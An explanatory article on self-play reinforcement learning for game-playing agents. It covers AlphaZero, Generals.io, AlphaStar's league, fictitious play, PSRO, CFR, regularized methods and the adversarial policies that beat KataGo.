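The program then plays more games with the updated network, and the cycle repeats. AlphaGo Zero first tested each new network against the one generating the games, and replaced the old network only if the new one won more than 55% of the test games. AlphaZero dropped this test and always generates games with the latest parameters.

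Silver and colleagues trained a separate AlphaZero network for each game, using 700,000 updates of 4,096 positions each. In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training. Once fully trained, it won 28 games against Stockfish, drew 72 and lost none. In shogi it beat Elmo, a champion program, by 90 wins to 8 with 2 draws, and in Go it won 60 games out of 100 against a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days. AlphaZero also arrived on its own at the 12 most common human chess openings. During play it examined about 80,000 chess positions per second and Stockfish about 70 million, so AlphaZero's network must have been much better at picking out the moves worth examining.

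### Learning from the result alone

Simple policy-gradient methods get a sparser training signal than AlphaGo does, as Dwarkesh Patel explains when introducing his interview *Eric Jang – Building AlphaGo from scratch*. AlphaGo's search provides a better target for every move, while a simple policy-gradient method gets one result for a long sequence of actions, so training has to determine which of them mattered.

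In its basic form, the method plays a batch of games and changes the parameters in proportion to the average of

(R − b) · ∇ log π(τ)

Here π is the policy, τ is one player's sequence of observations and actions in a game, and R is that player's result, such as +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The gradient ∇ log π(τ) is the direction in which to change the parameters to make the policy more likely to choose those actions again. The baseline b is an estimate of the player's average result. The update makes the player's actions more likely if R is above b and less likely if R is below b.

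A winning player often makes some bad moves, and the update makes those more likely too. Over many games this tends to even out, because bad moves occur more often in lost games than in won ones. Subtracting a good baseline from each result reduces the noise without changing the average update. The baseline should depend on who moves first. If a win scores +1 and a loss −1, and the first player wins 60% of games and loses the rest, the average result is +0.2 for the first player and −0.2 for the second. A win then counts as 0.8 for the first player and 1.2 for the second, who was less likely to win.

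In self-play, the same network occupies both seats. *GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that in a zero-sum game, the return averaged over both seats is always zero, whether the players are beginners or champions, so an algorithm can't improve the policy by trying to raise this average. Instead, the algorithm treats each seat in turn as the learner and works out which change to the policy would improve that seat's result if the opponent's policy stayed the same. It then adds the two changes together and applies them to the shared network.

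Two copies of the half-rock player from rock-paper-scissors average 0 against each other. But against a fixed copy, paper averages 1/4 and scissors averages -1/4, so the update makes paper more likely and scissors less likely. If the calculation had changed both copies' strategies at once, any gain one copy made by throwing more paper would have been an equal loss for the other, and the update would have been zero.

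When a policy plays rock, paper and scissors equally often, all three throws earn the same against a copy of it. No change of strategy would do better, so the average update is zero. This equilibrium is therefore a fixed point of the algorithm, but training won't necessarily reach it.

### A full case: Generals.io

Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) used this approach in a browser game with several thousand active players, as described in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*. Each player starts with one base, called a general, on a grid of up to 23 by 23 squares, and wins by capturing the opponent's general. Armies grow as a player takes territory and castles. Players see only their own squares and the ones next to them, plus a scoreboard with each side's total land and army. Both players move at the same time, every half second.

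The agent is a transformer with 15.35 million parameters, which is small by current standards. Its input is the visible board and a hand-designed memory of details such as the enemy general's location, once the agent has seen it. It outputs a probability for every possible move and an estimate of its chance of winning. The agent does not search ahead. The only reward is +1 for winning and −1 for losing, and a game that reaches 2,048 turns stops with a reward of 0 for both sides.

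Self-play games lasted about 730 turns on average, so one result at the end gives little guidance about any particular move. The estimate of the winning chances helps with this. If the agent's prospects after a move turn out better than the network had predicted, the move has a positive advantage, and training makes it more likely. The update uses a common algorithm called proximal policy optimization, or PPO, which maximizes the average of

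min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

A is the advantage of a move, and ρ is its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the policy that played the game. The clip function keeps ρ within the stated limits, and ε is 0.2 here. If a good move had a probability of 10% during play, raising it above 12% in that update doesn't increase the objective any further. This limits how much a few lucky games can change the policy. The objective also includes a small bonus for keeping the policy random, so that it doesn't settle on a narrow style too early.

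Training also uses a discount factor γ of 1, so the reward is worth the same whenever it arrives. Straka (2026) explains in *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning* that a lower value distorts play. A losing agent stalls to postpone its penalty instead of gambling on a comeback, and a winning agent takes unnecessary risks to collect its reward sooner.

Even this setup would not have worked on the full game at first, because the generals begin at least 17 steps apart and a network that moves at random hardly ever captures one. Straka and colleagues therefore began with the generals only 2 to 6 steps apart. They increased the distance whenever the agent won at least 60% of 512 test games against an opponent that moved at random. After five stages, the distance was 17 to 28 steps, as in real games.

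The version that played in public was not simply the final network. During training, the program also kept a moving average of the parameters:

average after this update = 0.999 × previous average + 0.001 × current parameters

The averaged network reflects roughly the last thousand updates. Straka and colleagues think that averaging smooths out abrupt changes and preserves some ability against opponents that the latest network no longer meets. At the end of a comparison between averaged and unaveraged networks from the same training runs, the averaged ones led by 32 points on the Elo scale used to rate chess players, which means winning about 55% of games. They were weaker only in the first few thousand updates, when the average still contained much of the untrained network.

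Many positions come from games that one side has already practically won, where the advantages of moves are close to zero. The program therefore trained only on the quarter of moves with the largest advantages, positive or negative, which halved the time per update.

Training took seven days on four GPUs. In two months on the public ladder, the agent won 946 of its 1,147 rated games, or 82.5%, and ranked first in all ten weekly standings. It won 189 games and lost 67 against one of the two strongest human players, and won 32 and lost 18 against the other.

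The 256-game record is stronger evidence than the 32 to 18 record, both because it is longer and because someone who plays the same agent that many times has many chances to find a weakness and use it again. Both opponents knew they were playing a program. A result of 32 to 18 would come up about 3% of the time between equal players. Neither record measures exploitability, and people have found ways to beat Go programs that seemed just as dominant. Straka also writes that other developers have since built on the published code and the agent has dropped to second place on the ladder.

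The network seems to have learned something about what its opponents hide. One of its 56 attention heads, the parts of a transformer that determine which inputs influence each other, tends to focus on the enemy general's likely location. After the two armies had met but before the agent had seen the general, this head focused on the correct 3-by-3 block of squares 32% of the time, compared with 1.6% for a random guess. Straka and colleagues note that they have not shown that the policy uses this information.

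### Opponents that improve with the learner

A learner gets little information from games whose result is almost certain. If a win earns +1 and a loss earns −1, the variance of the result is 4p(1 − p), where p is the probability of winning. It is 1 when the players are evenly matched and about 0.04 when one of them wins 99% of the time. A beginner who plays only grandmasters loses every game, whatever moves they try, so the results are hardly any help in telling good moves from bad ones. The same is true for a grandmaster who plays only beginners and wins every game.

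In a symmetric game, an agent and its copy are always evenly matched, and moves that used to win stop working as both improve. Researchers call this an automatic curriculum because the problems become harder without anyone designing them.

OpenAI's hide-and-seek study (Baker et al., 2020) is the best-known demonstration of self-play. Two teams played in a simulated space with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders earned rewards for staying out of sight and the seekers for seeing them, but neither team earned rewards for using the objects. The seekers first learned to chase the hiders, who then learned to build shelters out of boxes. The seekers learned to use ramps to get over the walls, so the hiders began locking the ramps in place before the search started. Later, the seekers learned to enter shelters by riding on top of a box, and the hiders learned to lock the boxes as well.

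Li and colleagues cite this study in *GAMESMITH* for the idea that playing both sides leads naturally to a curriculum. The study is good evidence that competition can produce a sequence of new problems, because each new skill was useful mainly against the skill the other team had just learned. But the space and its objects limited how far the sequence could go. Riding on boxes was also a quirk of the simulation, and training rewarded it like any other way of finding the hiders.

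Another limit of self-play is that it adjusts the opponent's strength but leaves the task unchanged. In Generals.io, two players who move at random are evenly matched, but they learn nothing if neither ever captures the other's general. Straka and colleagues had to make the task easier by hand before their agent could benefit from playing itself. This is less of a problem in chess and Go, where even random moves eventually end the game with a result.

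### What self-play requires

Self-play first requires a simulator, since the agent needs to play far more games than it could against people. The simulator's speed can determine which methods are practical. Straka's first Generals.io simulator ran at about 3,500 steps per second, and its replacement reaches more than 40 million on a single GPU. The 2026 agent trained on 260 billion steps, which would have taken more than a year at the first simulator's speed.

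The simulator also has to be accurate, because the agent will learn to exploit any errors in it. Straka and colleagues tested their Generals.io simulator by replaying 10,000 recorded games, and every square of the board matched the original game on every turn. This test was possible because Generals.io has exact rules and is itself a program. A simulator of traffic or a negotiation would have to include people, and nobody has exact rules for how people behave.

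Self-play also needs a rule that decides who won. In chess and Generals.io, a short program can check for checkmate or the capture of a general. The agents can't change the result by being persuasive, and the check is as reliable for very strong play as for weak play. Human judges may be less reliable for very strong play, since they can fail to see why a move they would never have considered is good. Without such a rule, the agents may learn to satisfy whatever method of judging replaces it rather than to win.

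The last requirement is computing power, though much less is needed than before. AlphaZero used 5,000 of Google's specialized processors to generate games and 64 newer ones to train the networks. In 2020, the open-source project KataGo cut the computation needed for a very strong self-taught Go program by a factor of 40, according to Eric Jang, a robotics researcher who has rebuilt AlphaGo himself. He estimates that a few thousand dollars of rented computing is now enough for work that once took a team of DeepMind scientists and millions of dollars.

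Training on a fixed dataset requires neither a simulator nor a way to tell who won, though someone must first have collected the data. A single pass through a few million moves takes only hours. These lower requirements are the main reason to use a fixed dataset even when self-play would eventually produce a stronger agent.

### Both methods in the same game

Go is a good game for comparing the two methods because handwritten rules never worked well for it. Plaat notes that programs had to learn about the game from databases or from self-play. AlphaGo Zero's developers tested both by training one network through self-play and another, with the same architecture, to predict the moves in human games.

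The human-trained network was stronger at the start, but the self-play network overtook it in playing strength within about a day. The human-trained network remained better at predicting the moves of professional players, which confirms that predicting experts and beating them are different skills. This also suggests the self-play network was winning partly with moves that professionals would not have chosen.

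Training the same network architecture on human games and through self-play gives a much better comparison than AlphaGo against AlphaGo Zero, whose architectures differed. The experiment shows that the self-play method as a whole beat the imitation method, but it doesn't isolate the effect of having an opponent that improves. The networks learned from different positions and different targets, since one predicted human moves and the other predicted the results of a search. They also had different amounts of data. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its first three days, while the archive of human games used for the original AlphaGo contained about 160,000.

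Ruoss and colleagues trained a chess network on Stockfish's labels, without an opponent, and their results suggest that the training targets account for a good part of such differences. AlphaZero's match against Stockfish doesn't help answer this question, because the version of Stockfish it played used handwritten features and a different kind of search, and did not learn from a fixed dataset.

The earlier Generals.io agent allows a more detailed comparison because its developers added self-play to a clone and measured the effect. Straka and Schmid (2025), in *Artificial Generals Intelligence*, began with 347,000 recorded games. Many were useless, including games in which both players sat idle for thousands of turns. A network trained on all of them learned to do nothing, because doing nothing was the most common action. They then kept only recent games of reasonable length with at least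 one highly rated player, which left 16,320 games, or about 9 million moves. They also found that a small set of games by strong players produced a better clone than a larger set of mixed quality.

Three hours of behaviour cloning on one GPU produced an agent that ranked around 150th on the human leaderboard. Straka and Schmid say it could beat mediocre players but had a narrow range of behaviour and was easy to exploit. They then trained the same network further by self-play. The resulting agent beat the cloned one in 68.8% of 2,000 games and, by Straka's account, rose to around 100th place.

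This comparison changes almost only one factor, because both agents had the same architecture and had learned from the same human games. The second agent had also trained for longer, but a clone that already predicts its dataset well has little to gain from more training on it. Most of the improvement therefore probably came from the second agent learning from its own games. As with Go, the experiment can't separate the effect of the new data from that of the reward for winning.

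Self-play also made the agent's style worse in one respect. It became extremely aggressive, gathering its army and attacking in almost every game, and experienced players who defended well could beat it. Straka and Schmid responded by changing the reward. In addition to the result of the game, the agent received a reward at every step for improving its position relative to the opponent's, measured in land, army and castles:

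shaped reward = original reward + γ · φ(next state) − φ(current state)

The function φ is high when the agent is ahead in material. Rewards of this form leave the best policies unchanged, because the extra amounts cancel over a whole game except for a part that the agent's choices can't affect. But they change what the agent learns in a limited time. The agent trained with the shaped reward beat the one trained without it in 71.9% of games. Only the reward differed, so this comparison isolates the effect of reward shaping and doesn't test the effect of human data. In a final step, the developers trained the agent against a small pool of different opponents, and this version beat the previous one in 70.2% of games. AlphaStar also kept a collection of past opponents. The finished Generals.io agent reached the top 25, although it won only about 10% of its games against the very best players.

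The 2026 agent used no human games, no reward shaping and no pool of opponents. It played its predecessor and won 22 games, losing one because of a connection failure. This result doesn't show that the human games had been holding the earlier agent back, because almost everything else had changed too. The new agent had a different type of network, averaged parameters, and trained on four GPUs for a week, compared with one GPU for 36 hours. The biggest change was probably the amount of experience. The old agent learned from about 143 million self-play samples, while the new one trained for 260 billion steps, roughly 1,800 times as many.

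Straka sees the human games as a workaround for a slow simulator. If an agent can play only a limited number of games, starting from a clone that can already attack keeps it from using most of them on random moves. With a fast simulator and a distance curriculum, the agent can learn to attack without a clone. The results support the claim that human data are unnecessary in this game, given enough computing power, but they don't show whether starting from a clone would still save time, or whether it would make the final agent worse by steering it towards a particular style. Straka suspects that the first agent's aggressive style came partly from its human starting point, but testing this would require running the new training twice, once from a clone and once from random parameters, with everything else the same.

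Straka and colleagues ran a controlled test of reward shaping, with four training runs using shaped rewards and four using only wins and losses. After 24 hours, the agents with shaped rewards led by an average of 150 Elo points. After 48 hours the lead had fallen to 90, and the best agent trained only on wins and losses was rated above two of the four shaped ones. Straka's account of the project describes shaping as slower from the start, but the controlled test is better evidence. It suggests that human knowledge of what a good position looks like helps most when the agent has little experience. The same may well be true of knowledge from human games, though it enters training in a different way and hasn't been tested like this.

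## Why self-play can go in circles, and the methods that stop it

Suppose a rock-paper-scissors agent trains by finding the best response to its previous version. If the first version always throws rock, the second always throws paper, the third always throws scissors, and the fourth always throws rock again. Each version wins every round against the one before it, so a developer who tested only against the previous version would think the agent was steadily improving, even though every version has an exploitability of 1, the worst possible.

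Taking smaller steps doesn't solve the problem. A gradual method might multiply the probability of each throw by e^(ηq), where q is the throw's average payoff against a copy of the current policy and η sets the step size, and then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Suppose it starts from the player who throws rock half the time, with η = 1. After five updates, the policy throws paper 61% of the time, and its exploitability has risen from 0.25 to 0.47. The product of the three probabilities, which is largest at the equilibrium, where all three throws are equally likely, helps explain this. The three payoffs add up to zero, so the multiplications leave the product unchanged, but the rescaling always reduces it. The policy therefore spirals away from the equilibrium. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025)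 write that policy-gradient self-play generally cycles, diverges or behaves chaotically in games with hidden information or simultaneous moves.

One solution is to respond to the average of all earlier versions instead of the latest one. The agent again starts with rock and then paper. The third version also throws paper, because paper is the best response to an even mix of rock and paper. The next three throw scissors, if the agent breaks one tie in favour of scissors. The average of these six versions throws rock 1/6 of the time, paper 1/3 and scissors 1/2. Rock beats this average half the time and loses a third of the time, so it earns 1/6 per round, and no other throw earns more. The exploitability of the average has fallen from 1 to 1/6, even though each of the six versions is still fully exploitable.

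### Cycles in real games

Rock-paper-scissors is a non-transitive game, meaning A can beat B and B can beat C without A beating C. In a transitive game, an agent that beats its previous version also beats everything that version beat, so a single copy is a good enough opponent. Most real games are somewhere in between. In chess, a stronger player usually beats a weaker one, but an opening may do well against one style and badly against another.

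*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proved that games such as Go contain enormous cycles. The proof uses strategies that spend the early moves sending each other a code number. The two players then look up in a shared list which of them should win, and the other loses on purpose. In Go, each player can send at least 1,000 bits before the moves decide the result, so the list can arrange 2^1000 strategies in any pattern of wins and losses, including one long cycle. Nobody plays Go like this, and the proof does not show that an agent in training would run into these cycles.

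In "Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops", Czarnecki and colleagues compared a large sample of agents in each of nine games, including Connect Four, Go on a 3-by-3 board and StarCraft II. Most of the agents were search programs that looked different distances ahead, and some tried to lose. The researchers computed an equilibrium among all the agents, set aside the agents in that equilibrium as the strongest group, and repeated this with the rest. A large group suggests a lot of cycling, because the equilibrium has to mix many agents when none of them is best. The groups were largest at middling skill and shrank towards both the top and the bottom, which gives the spinning-top shape in the paper's title.

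This fits human players' experience that style seems to matter less as play approaches perfection. But the researchers sampled only about 1,000 search programs per game, while tic-tac-toe alone has more than 10^567 distinct strategies, so the shape may partly reflect how they chose the agents. The shape also doesn't hold in Blotto, a game where players divide their troops among several battlefields. There, the groups kept growing with skill.

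Czarnecki and colleagues then simulated training with a population of opponents. They started with the weakest agents and repeatedly replaced the oldest member with the weakest agent that beat the population on average. Small populations went in circles. Populations above a certain size, which differed between games, reached the strongest strategies in almost every experiment. In an artificial game made entirely of cycles, no population size was enough.

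If cycling is worst at middling skill, an agent that starts above that level needs fewer opponents to avoid it. Czarnecki and colleagues point out that imitating human players or searching ahead can provide such a start. This would be a reason to train on a fixed dataset before self-play, even if the agent could eventually learn everything in the dataset on its own. But their simulated training always began with the weakest agents, so it doesn't test the idea directly.

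### Fictitious play

Straka and colleagues describe the training of many game-playing systems as two nested loops. The inner loop trains a policy against a pool of opponents, and the outer loop decides who is in the pool. In plain self-play, the pool contains only the current policy. Fictitious play, the averaging method from the rock-paper-scissors example, puts every earlier version in it:

πₜ = best response to the average of π₁, …, πₜ₋₁

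In a two-player zero-sum game, the exploitability of the average of past versions approaches zero as the number of versions grows. To play the average, the agent picks one past version at random before the game and follows it until the end. This differs from averaging the move probabilities in each situation. Suppose one version often reaches a certain endgame and another never does. If the agent picks a version before the game, only the first ever plays that endgame. Averaging the probabilities would mix in moves from the second, which never had a reason to learn it.

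Developers can't compute an exact best response in a large game, so they train a neural network to find an approximate one. Each new version then requires solving another reinforcement learning problem, and the average may need many versions. Neural fictitious self-play (NFSP) avoids storing them all by using two networks. One learns a best response by reinforcement learning. The other learns by behaviour cloning from a large sample of the actions the first network has chosen during training, so it approximates the average of the past versions. The agent plays mostly from the second network, and by default uses the best response with a probability of 0.1.

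NFSP therefore uses imitation inside self-play to reproduce the average strategy, a task that suits imitation well. The average includes past choices that the latest version would reject, and NFSP keeps them because the theorem's guarantee applies to the average. However, the theorem assumes exact best responses and an exact average, and neural networks only approximate both.

### Double oracle and policy-space response oracles

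Fictitious play gives every past version the same weight, including ones that are no longer useful. The double oracle method instead works out how best to mix them. It treats the choice of a version as a game in itself, in which each player picks one of the existing versions and receives its average result against the other player's pick. The rule for adding a version is

πₜ = best response to σₜ

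where σₜ is an equilibrium of the game restricted to the versions found so far. If the agent starts with rock, it adds paper. Between rock and paper, the equilibrium is always to choose paper, so the agent adds scissors. The equilibrium among all three is the equal mix, which nobody can exploit, and the method stops. After three versions, fictitious play had an exploitability of 1/3.

The mixture's exploitability also approaches zero in general, but it may do so slowly. A pool of ten versions can't produce an equilibrium that mixes a thousand different strategies unless some of the versions are themselves mixtures. This could be a serious problem in games like Blotto, with its growing groups of strategies.

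Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) applies the method to large games. A neural network learns each new best response by reinforcement learning, and the program estimates the table of results by having the versions play each other. The pool's equilibrium can look safe even when a strategy outside the pool could exploit it, because the calculation considers only existing versions. If reinforcement learning fails to find a good counter-strategy, PSRO adds a weak version to the pool, and the failed search may look like evidence that the equilibrium is safe.

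### Counterfactual regret minimization

Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) doesn't compute best responses at all. It keeps a running total of each action's regret, the amount by which the action would have done better than what the player actually did. Suppose a player throws rock and loses to paper, which scores −1. Paper would have scored 0 and scissors 1, so their regrets are 1 and 2. A common rule then chooses actions in proportion to their positive regrets:

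πₜ₊₁(a) = R⁺(a) / Σ R⁺(b)

R⁺(a) is the total regret of action a, or zero if the total is negative, and the sum runs over all available actions. The player therefore throws paper next with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3. Actions that would have done well become more likely, but the probabilities change less as the totals grow.

To see why the guarantee holds, suppose that after many rounds the first player's average payoff is u, and no fixed strategy would have earned more than u + ε₁. Then a best response to the second player's average play earns at most u + ε₁. In a zero-sum game the second player's average payoff is −u, so by the same reasoning a best response to the first player's average play earns at most −u + ε₂, where ε₂ is the second player's equivalent of ε₁. Adding the two bounds cancels u, so the exploitabilities of the two average strategies add up to at most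 ε₁ + ε₂. Under the rule above, ε₁ and ε₂ shrink at least as fast as 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds.

A game with several steps has too many complete strategies to track the regret of each one. Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) instead tracks regrets separately in every situation a player can face. It weights each result by the probability that chance and the opponent's moves would have led to that situation if the player had tried to reach it, which is why the method is called "counterfactual". With these weights, low regret in every situation ensures low regret over the whole game.

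When a computer can go through the whole game, CFR usually works much faster than fictitious play. Rudolph and colleagues ran both for 512 iterations on a version of tic-tac-toe in which players can't see each other's moves and lose a turn if they choose an occupied square. Fictitious play's average strategy was about 18 times as exploitable as CFR's.

This advantage is harder to keep with neural networks. A program that can only sample games has to give unlikely ones extra weight to compensate for their rarity. A sequence with a probability of 1 in 1,000 counts a thousand times when it occurs, which makes the training signal extremely noisy. A newer method, ESCHER, avoids these weights, but it has to gather its games by choosing moves uniformly at random, which may rarely lead to the situations that matter.

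### AlphaStar's league

DeepMind trained AlphaStar against both past opponents and agents trained specifically to find weaknesses. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) call this arrangement a league in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. It had three main agents, one for each of the game's playable races, and nine exploiters. The program regularly saved frozen copies of all of them, and after 44 days the league had almost 900 players.

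The main agents played 35% of their games against current main agents and 50% against past members of the league. In the past-member games, the program favoured difficult opponents. It chose opponent B for agent A with a probability proportional to

(1 − P[A beats B])^p

where p sets how strongly it favours them. If A beats three opponents 90%, 50% and 10% of the time and p is 2, it meets them in about 1%, 23% and 76% of these games. Fictitious play would choose each a third of the time and waste many games on opponents that A already beats. The remaining 15% of games were mostly against past exploiters and old main agents that the current one could no longer beat.

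Three of the exploiters trained only against the main agents, and the other six against the whole league. Because an exploiter didn't need to be good in general, it could specialize in a surprise attack that only worked against current play, and the main agents then had to learn to defend against it. The program saved a copy of an exploiter once it won more than 70% of its games against its targets, or after a time limit. It also often reset the exploiter to a clone of human players so that it would look for a different weakness.

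In games between league members, Vinyals and colleagues counted about 3 million rock-paper-scissors cycles that included at least one exploiter, but only about 200 among the main agents. They counted a cycle only if each member beat the next in at least 70% of games. Newer main agents consistently beat older ones, so the main agents had largely stopped going in circles.

A smaller experiment, with one map, one race and no exploiters, compared ways of choosing opponents. The ratings come from games against a separate set of test agents. The last column gives the agent's win rate against the past version it did worst against, averaged over training.

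| Opponents in training | Rating | Win rate against the most difficult past version |
|---|---|---|
| Current version only | 1519 | 46% |
| All past versions equally | 1143 | 69% |
| Past versions, difficult ones more often | 1273 | 70% |
| Half current version, half difficult past versions | 1540 | 71% |

Plain self-play produced almost as strong an agent as the best mixture did, but that agent lost more often than it won against at least one of its own past versions. Playing all past versions equally often fixed most of the forgetting but slowed learning considerably. Adding both kinds of exploiter to the mixture raised the main agent's rating from 1540 to 1824. This is good evidence that exploiters help in StarCraft II, but using them means training more agents, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation. Vinyals and colleagues do not prove that a league converges.

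AlphaStar also provides one of the clearest comparisons between a clone and an agent then trained by self-play. The clone learned from 971,000 recorded games by players in roughly the top 22%, and then from 16,000 games won by players rated above 6,200. It reached an average rating of 3,699 on the public ladder, above 84% of ranked players. After self-play, the final agents were rated between 5,835 and 6,275, depending on the race, above 99.8% of ranked players. The clone was about 2,500 points below the players whose wins it was trained on last, probably in part because of compounding errors.

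We can't tell from the final agents what self-play would achieve without human data, because they started from the clone. During league training they were also penalized for departing from the clone's choices and sometimes rewarded for following human build orders. In the smaller experiment, imitation alone did much better than self-play alone. The clone was rated 936, while an agent trained without any human data reached only 149, below the 418 of the game's own "very easy" program. Vinyals and colleagues explain that an agent that already knows how to use ground units does worse at first if it builds aircraft, and is very unlikely to discover by chance the thousands of steps needed to use them well. More training might have helped the self-play agent.

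### Regularized learning

Another way to stop cycling is to keep the current policy as the only opponent and change how the policy learns. Magnetic mirror descent (MMD) chooses each new policy π to maximize

E[q(a)] − α · KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) · KL(π, πₜ)

The first term is the policy's expected payoff, where q(a) is the value of action a. KL measures how much two policies differ and is zero when they are identical. The middle term pulls the new policy towards a fixed reference policy ρ, called the magnet, and α sets the strength of the pull. If ρ chooses all actions with equal probability, this term rewards randomness, much as an entropy bonus does in other policy-gradient methods. The last term keeps the new policy close to the current one, πₜ.

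Setting α to zero gives the gradual rock-paper-scissors method that spiralled outwards and reached an exploitability of 0.47. With α = 1 and the same starting point and step size, exploitability after five updates is about 0.02. The pull towards the magnet outweighs the outward drift, so the policy spirals into the equal mix.

The example is favourable because its magnet, the uniform policy, is also the equilibrium. In most games the equilibrium isn't uniform, so the policy settles some distance away from it. A smaller α reduces this error but also weakens the pull that stops the cycling. R-NaD (regularized Nash dynamics), which DeepMind used for the board game Stratego, addresses this by periodically updating the reference policy during training. It still penalizes departures from the reference through the rewards, but the policy isn't permanently held near its starting point.

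These methods aim for a final policy that is safe to use by itself. Fictitious play and CFR guarantee only that the average of the policies from training is safe, and double oracle guarantees only that a mixture of policies is safe, so developers have to store many policies or train another network to imitate them. Rudolph and colleagues report that MMD performed about as well as CFR in games small enough to store the policy as a table. This experimental result doesn't guarantee that a neural network trained with MMD will converge in a large game.

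### Whether the extra machinery is needed

Rudolph and colleagues noticed that PPO, the algorithm behind the Generals.io agent, has counterparts to all three terms in MMD's update: it maximizes expected payoff, clips large changes and usually adds an entropy bonus. Earlier studies had found that PPO did poorly in games with hidden information, but Rudolph and colleagues suspected that those studies had used bad settings. They hypothesized that well-tuned policy gradient methods are at least as good as neural methods based on fictitious play, double oracle or CFR.

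They tested this in five games, including a dice game with bluffing and hidden-move versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex, where players try to connect opposite sides of a board. Each game has 6 million to 27 million situations that a player can tell apart, compared with 936 in Leduc poker, a common test game. The researchers wrote software that can compute exploitability exactly in games of this size, usually in 30 to 90 seconds.

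Rudolph and colleagues compared PPO, MMD and a third policy-gradient method, PPG, with NFSP, PSRO, ESCHER and R-NaD. For each algorithm and game, they tried 50 combinations of settings with 3 runs each, then tested the best 5 combinations with 10 new runs each, for a total of 7,000 runs of 10 million steps each. The new runs matter because the best result among 50 combinations will be partly due to luck.

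The three ordinary policy-gradient methods did best and were roughly equal. NFSP and R-NaD matched them in a few cases but usually did worse. PSRO was mostly far behind, and ESCHER was uncompetitive in every game. Direct matches between the agents produced a similar ranking.

In the version of dark Hex where a player who picks an occupied cell loses a turn, MMD had an exploitability of about 0.20. PSRO's was at least 0.75 with 90% of the settings tried, and the maximum of 1 with at least half of them. In standard hidden-move tic-tac-toe, MMD's exploitability was about 0.14, while PSRO's was at least 0.79 with 90% of its settings. The MMD figures may be too low because they come from a separate check that only approximated the best response, but the gap is large enough that this probably doesn't change the ranking.

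An exploitability of 0.20 is still far from safe, because in a game without draws it means a best-responding opponent wins 60% of games. A variant of CFR that went through the whole game reached about 0.001 or less in the same version of Hex, so the study gives no reason to replace CFR where a computer can enumerate every situation. The comparison concerns neural networks that learn from sampled games.

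The entropy bonus explains much of the disagreement with earlier work. The policy-gradient methods did best on average when its weight was between 0.05 and 0.2, but the default in seven popular software libraries is between 0 and 0.01. Earlier researchers who used the defaults therefore trained with little of the regularization that prevents cycling. The successful methods in this study are simpler than a league or PSRO, but they are regularized, unlike the self-play that goes in circles in rock-paper-scissors.

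The result is tentative for several reasons. Four of the five games are closely related, and the study used the original versions of NFSP and PSRO, although other researchers have proposed dozens of improvements. The policy-gradient methods also started from an entropy setting that had worked well in earlier research on MMD, while most other settings were software defaults. PSRO might need more than 10 million steps because it trains many best responses in turn, but when Rudolph and colleagues gave each best response up to 20 times as many training games, the results got worse. They don't claim to have proved their hypothesis, and they published their software so that others can test it.

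Results from larger games support part of their case. Straka and colleagues' agent reached the top of the Generals.io ladder after training only against its current version, with an entropy bonus and no league. So a pool of past opponents isn't always necessary for beating strong human players. A pool might still have helped, but nobody trained a league on the same game with the same amount of computation to find out.

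Such results also cannot show that an agent is close to equilibrium. Calculating exploitability exactly requires accounting for every situation a player might face, which is impossible in StarCraft II or Generals.io. Researchers can train an opponent to beat the agent, but the opponent's winnings give only a lower limit on exploitability. If the opponent fails, the agent may be hard to exploit, or the training may have missed a strategy that works.

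## Weaknesses that remain in strong self-play agents

Suppose a Go program misjudges a type of position that decides only one in every 10,000 of the games it plays against itself. The mistake barely affects its rating, and training provides few examples for correcting it. But an opponent who knows how to bring about such a position can win every game. A program can therefore be far stronger than any human on average and still be almost maximally exploitable.

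Self-play agents are still subject to a form of distribution shift. A self-play agent is less prone to compounding errors than an agent trained to imitate a fixed dataset, because it practises in the positions that its own moves lead to. However, its opponents are copies of itself, so it gets little practice in positions that arise only after moves it rates as bad.

### How researchers beat KataGo

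Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for such positions by training an adversary to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo's parameters stayed frozen, so the adversary was learning a best response to a fixed policy. The adversary could make only legal moves. It could run KataGo's network on any position, as anyone with a copy can, but it had no access to the parameters.

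The adversary learned much as AlphaZero does, with two changes. Its network trained only on the adversary's own moves, to avoid learning to imitate KataGo. Its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, whereas ordinary self-play would have assumed an opponent that plays like the adversary. Because the adversary started with random parameters, it first played early versions of KataGo that didn't use search. As its win rate rose, it moved on to later versions, and then to versions that used search.

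The first adversary exploited the scoring rules by getting KataGo, playing without search, to pass too early and end the game while behind on points. It won 99.9% of games, and training it took 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule against premature passing, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program.

A second adversary, trained against the patched program with about 14% of KataGo's training computation, found a mistake in how KataGo evaluates the board. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones around a smaller group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game. Often the estimate falls only one move before the capture, when it is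 too late to save the ring.

The same adversary also beat the original, unpatched KataGo, even when KataGo searched far more than it would in normal play:

| KataGo's simulations per move | Adversary's win rate | Games played |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

With 4,096 simulations, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. With 10 million, it can take more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer. More search clearly helps, although the last two win rates could be off by ten percentage points or more because they come from few games.

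These results put a lower limit on KataGo's exploitability. If a win scores 1 and a loss −1, an adversary that wins 97.3% of games averages about 0.95. The value of the game is 0 when players take each colour equally often, so KataGo's exploitability at 4,096 simulations is at least about 0.95. The maximum is 1, which is the exploitability of a player who always throws rock in rock-paper-scissors.

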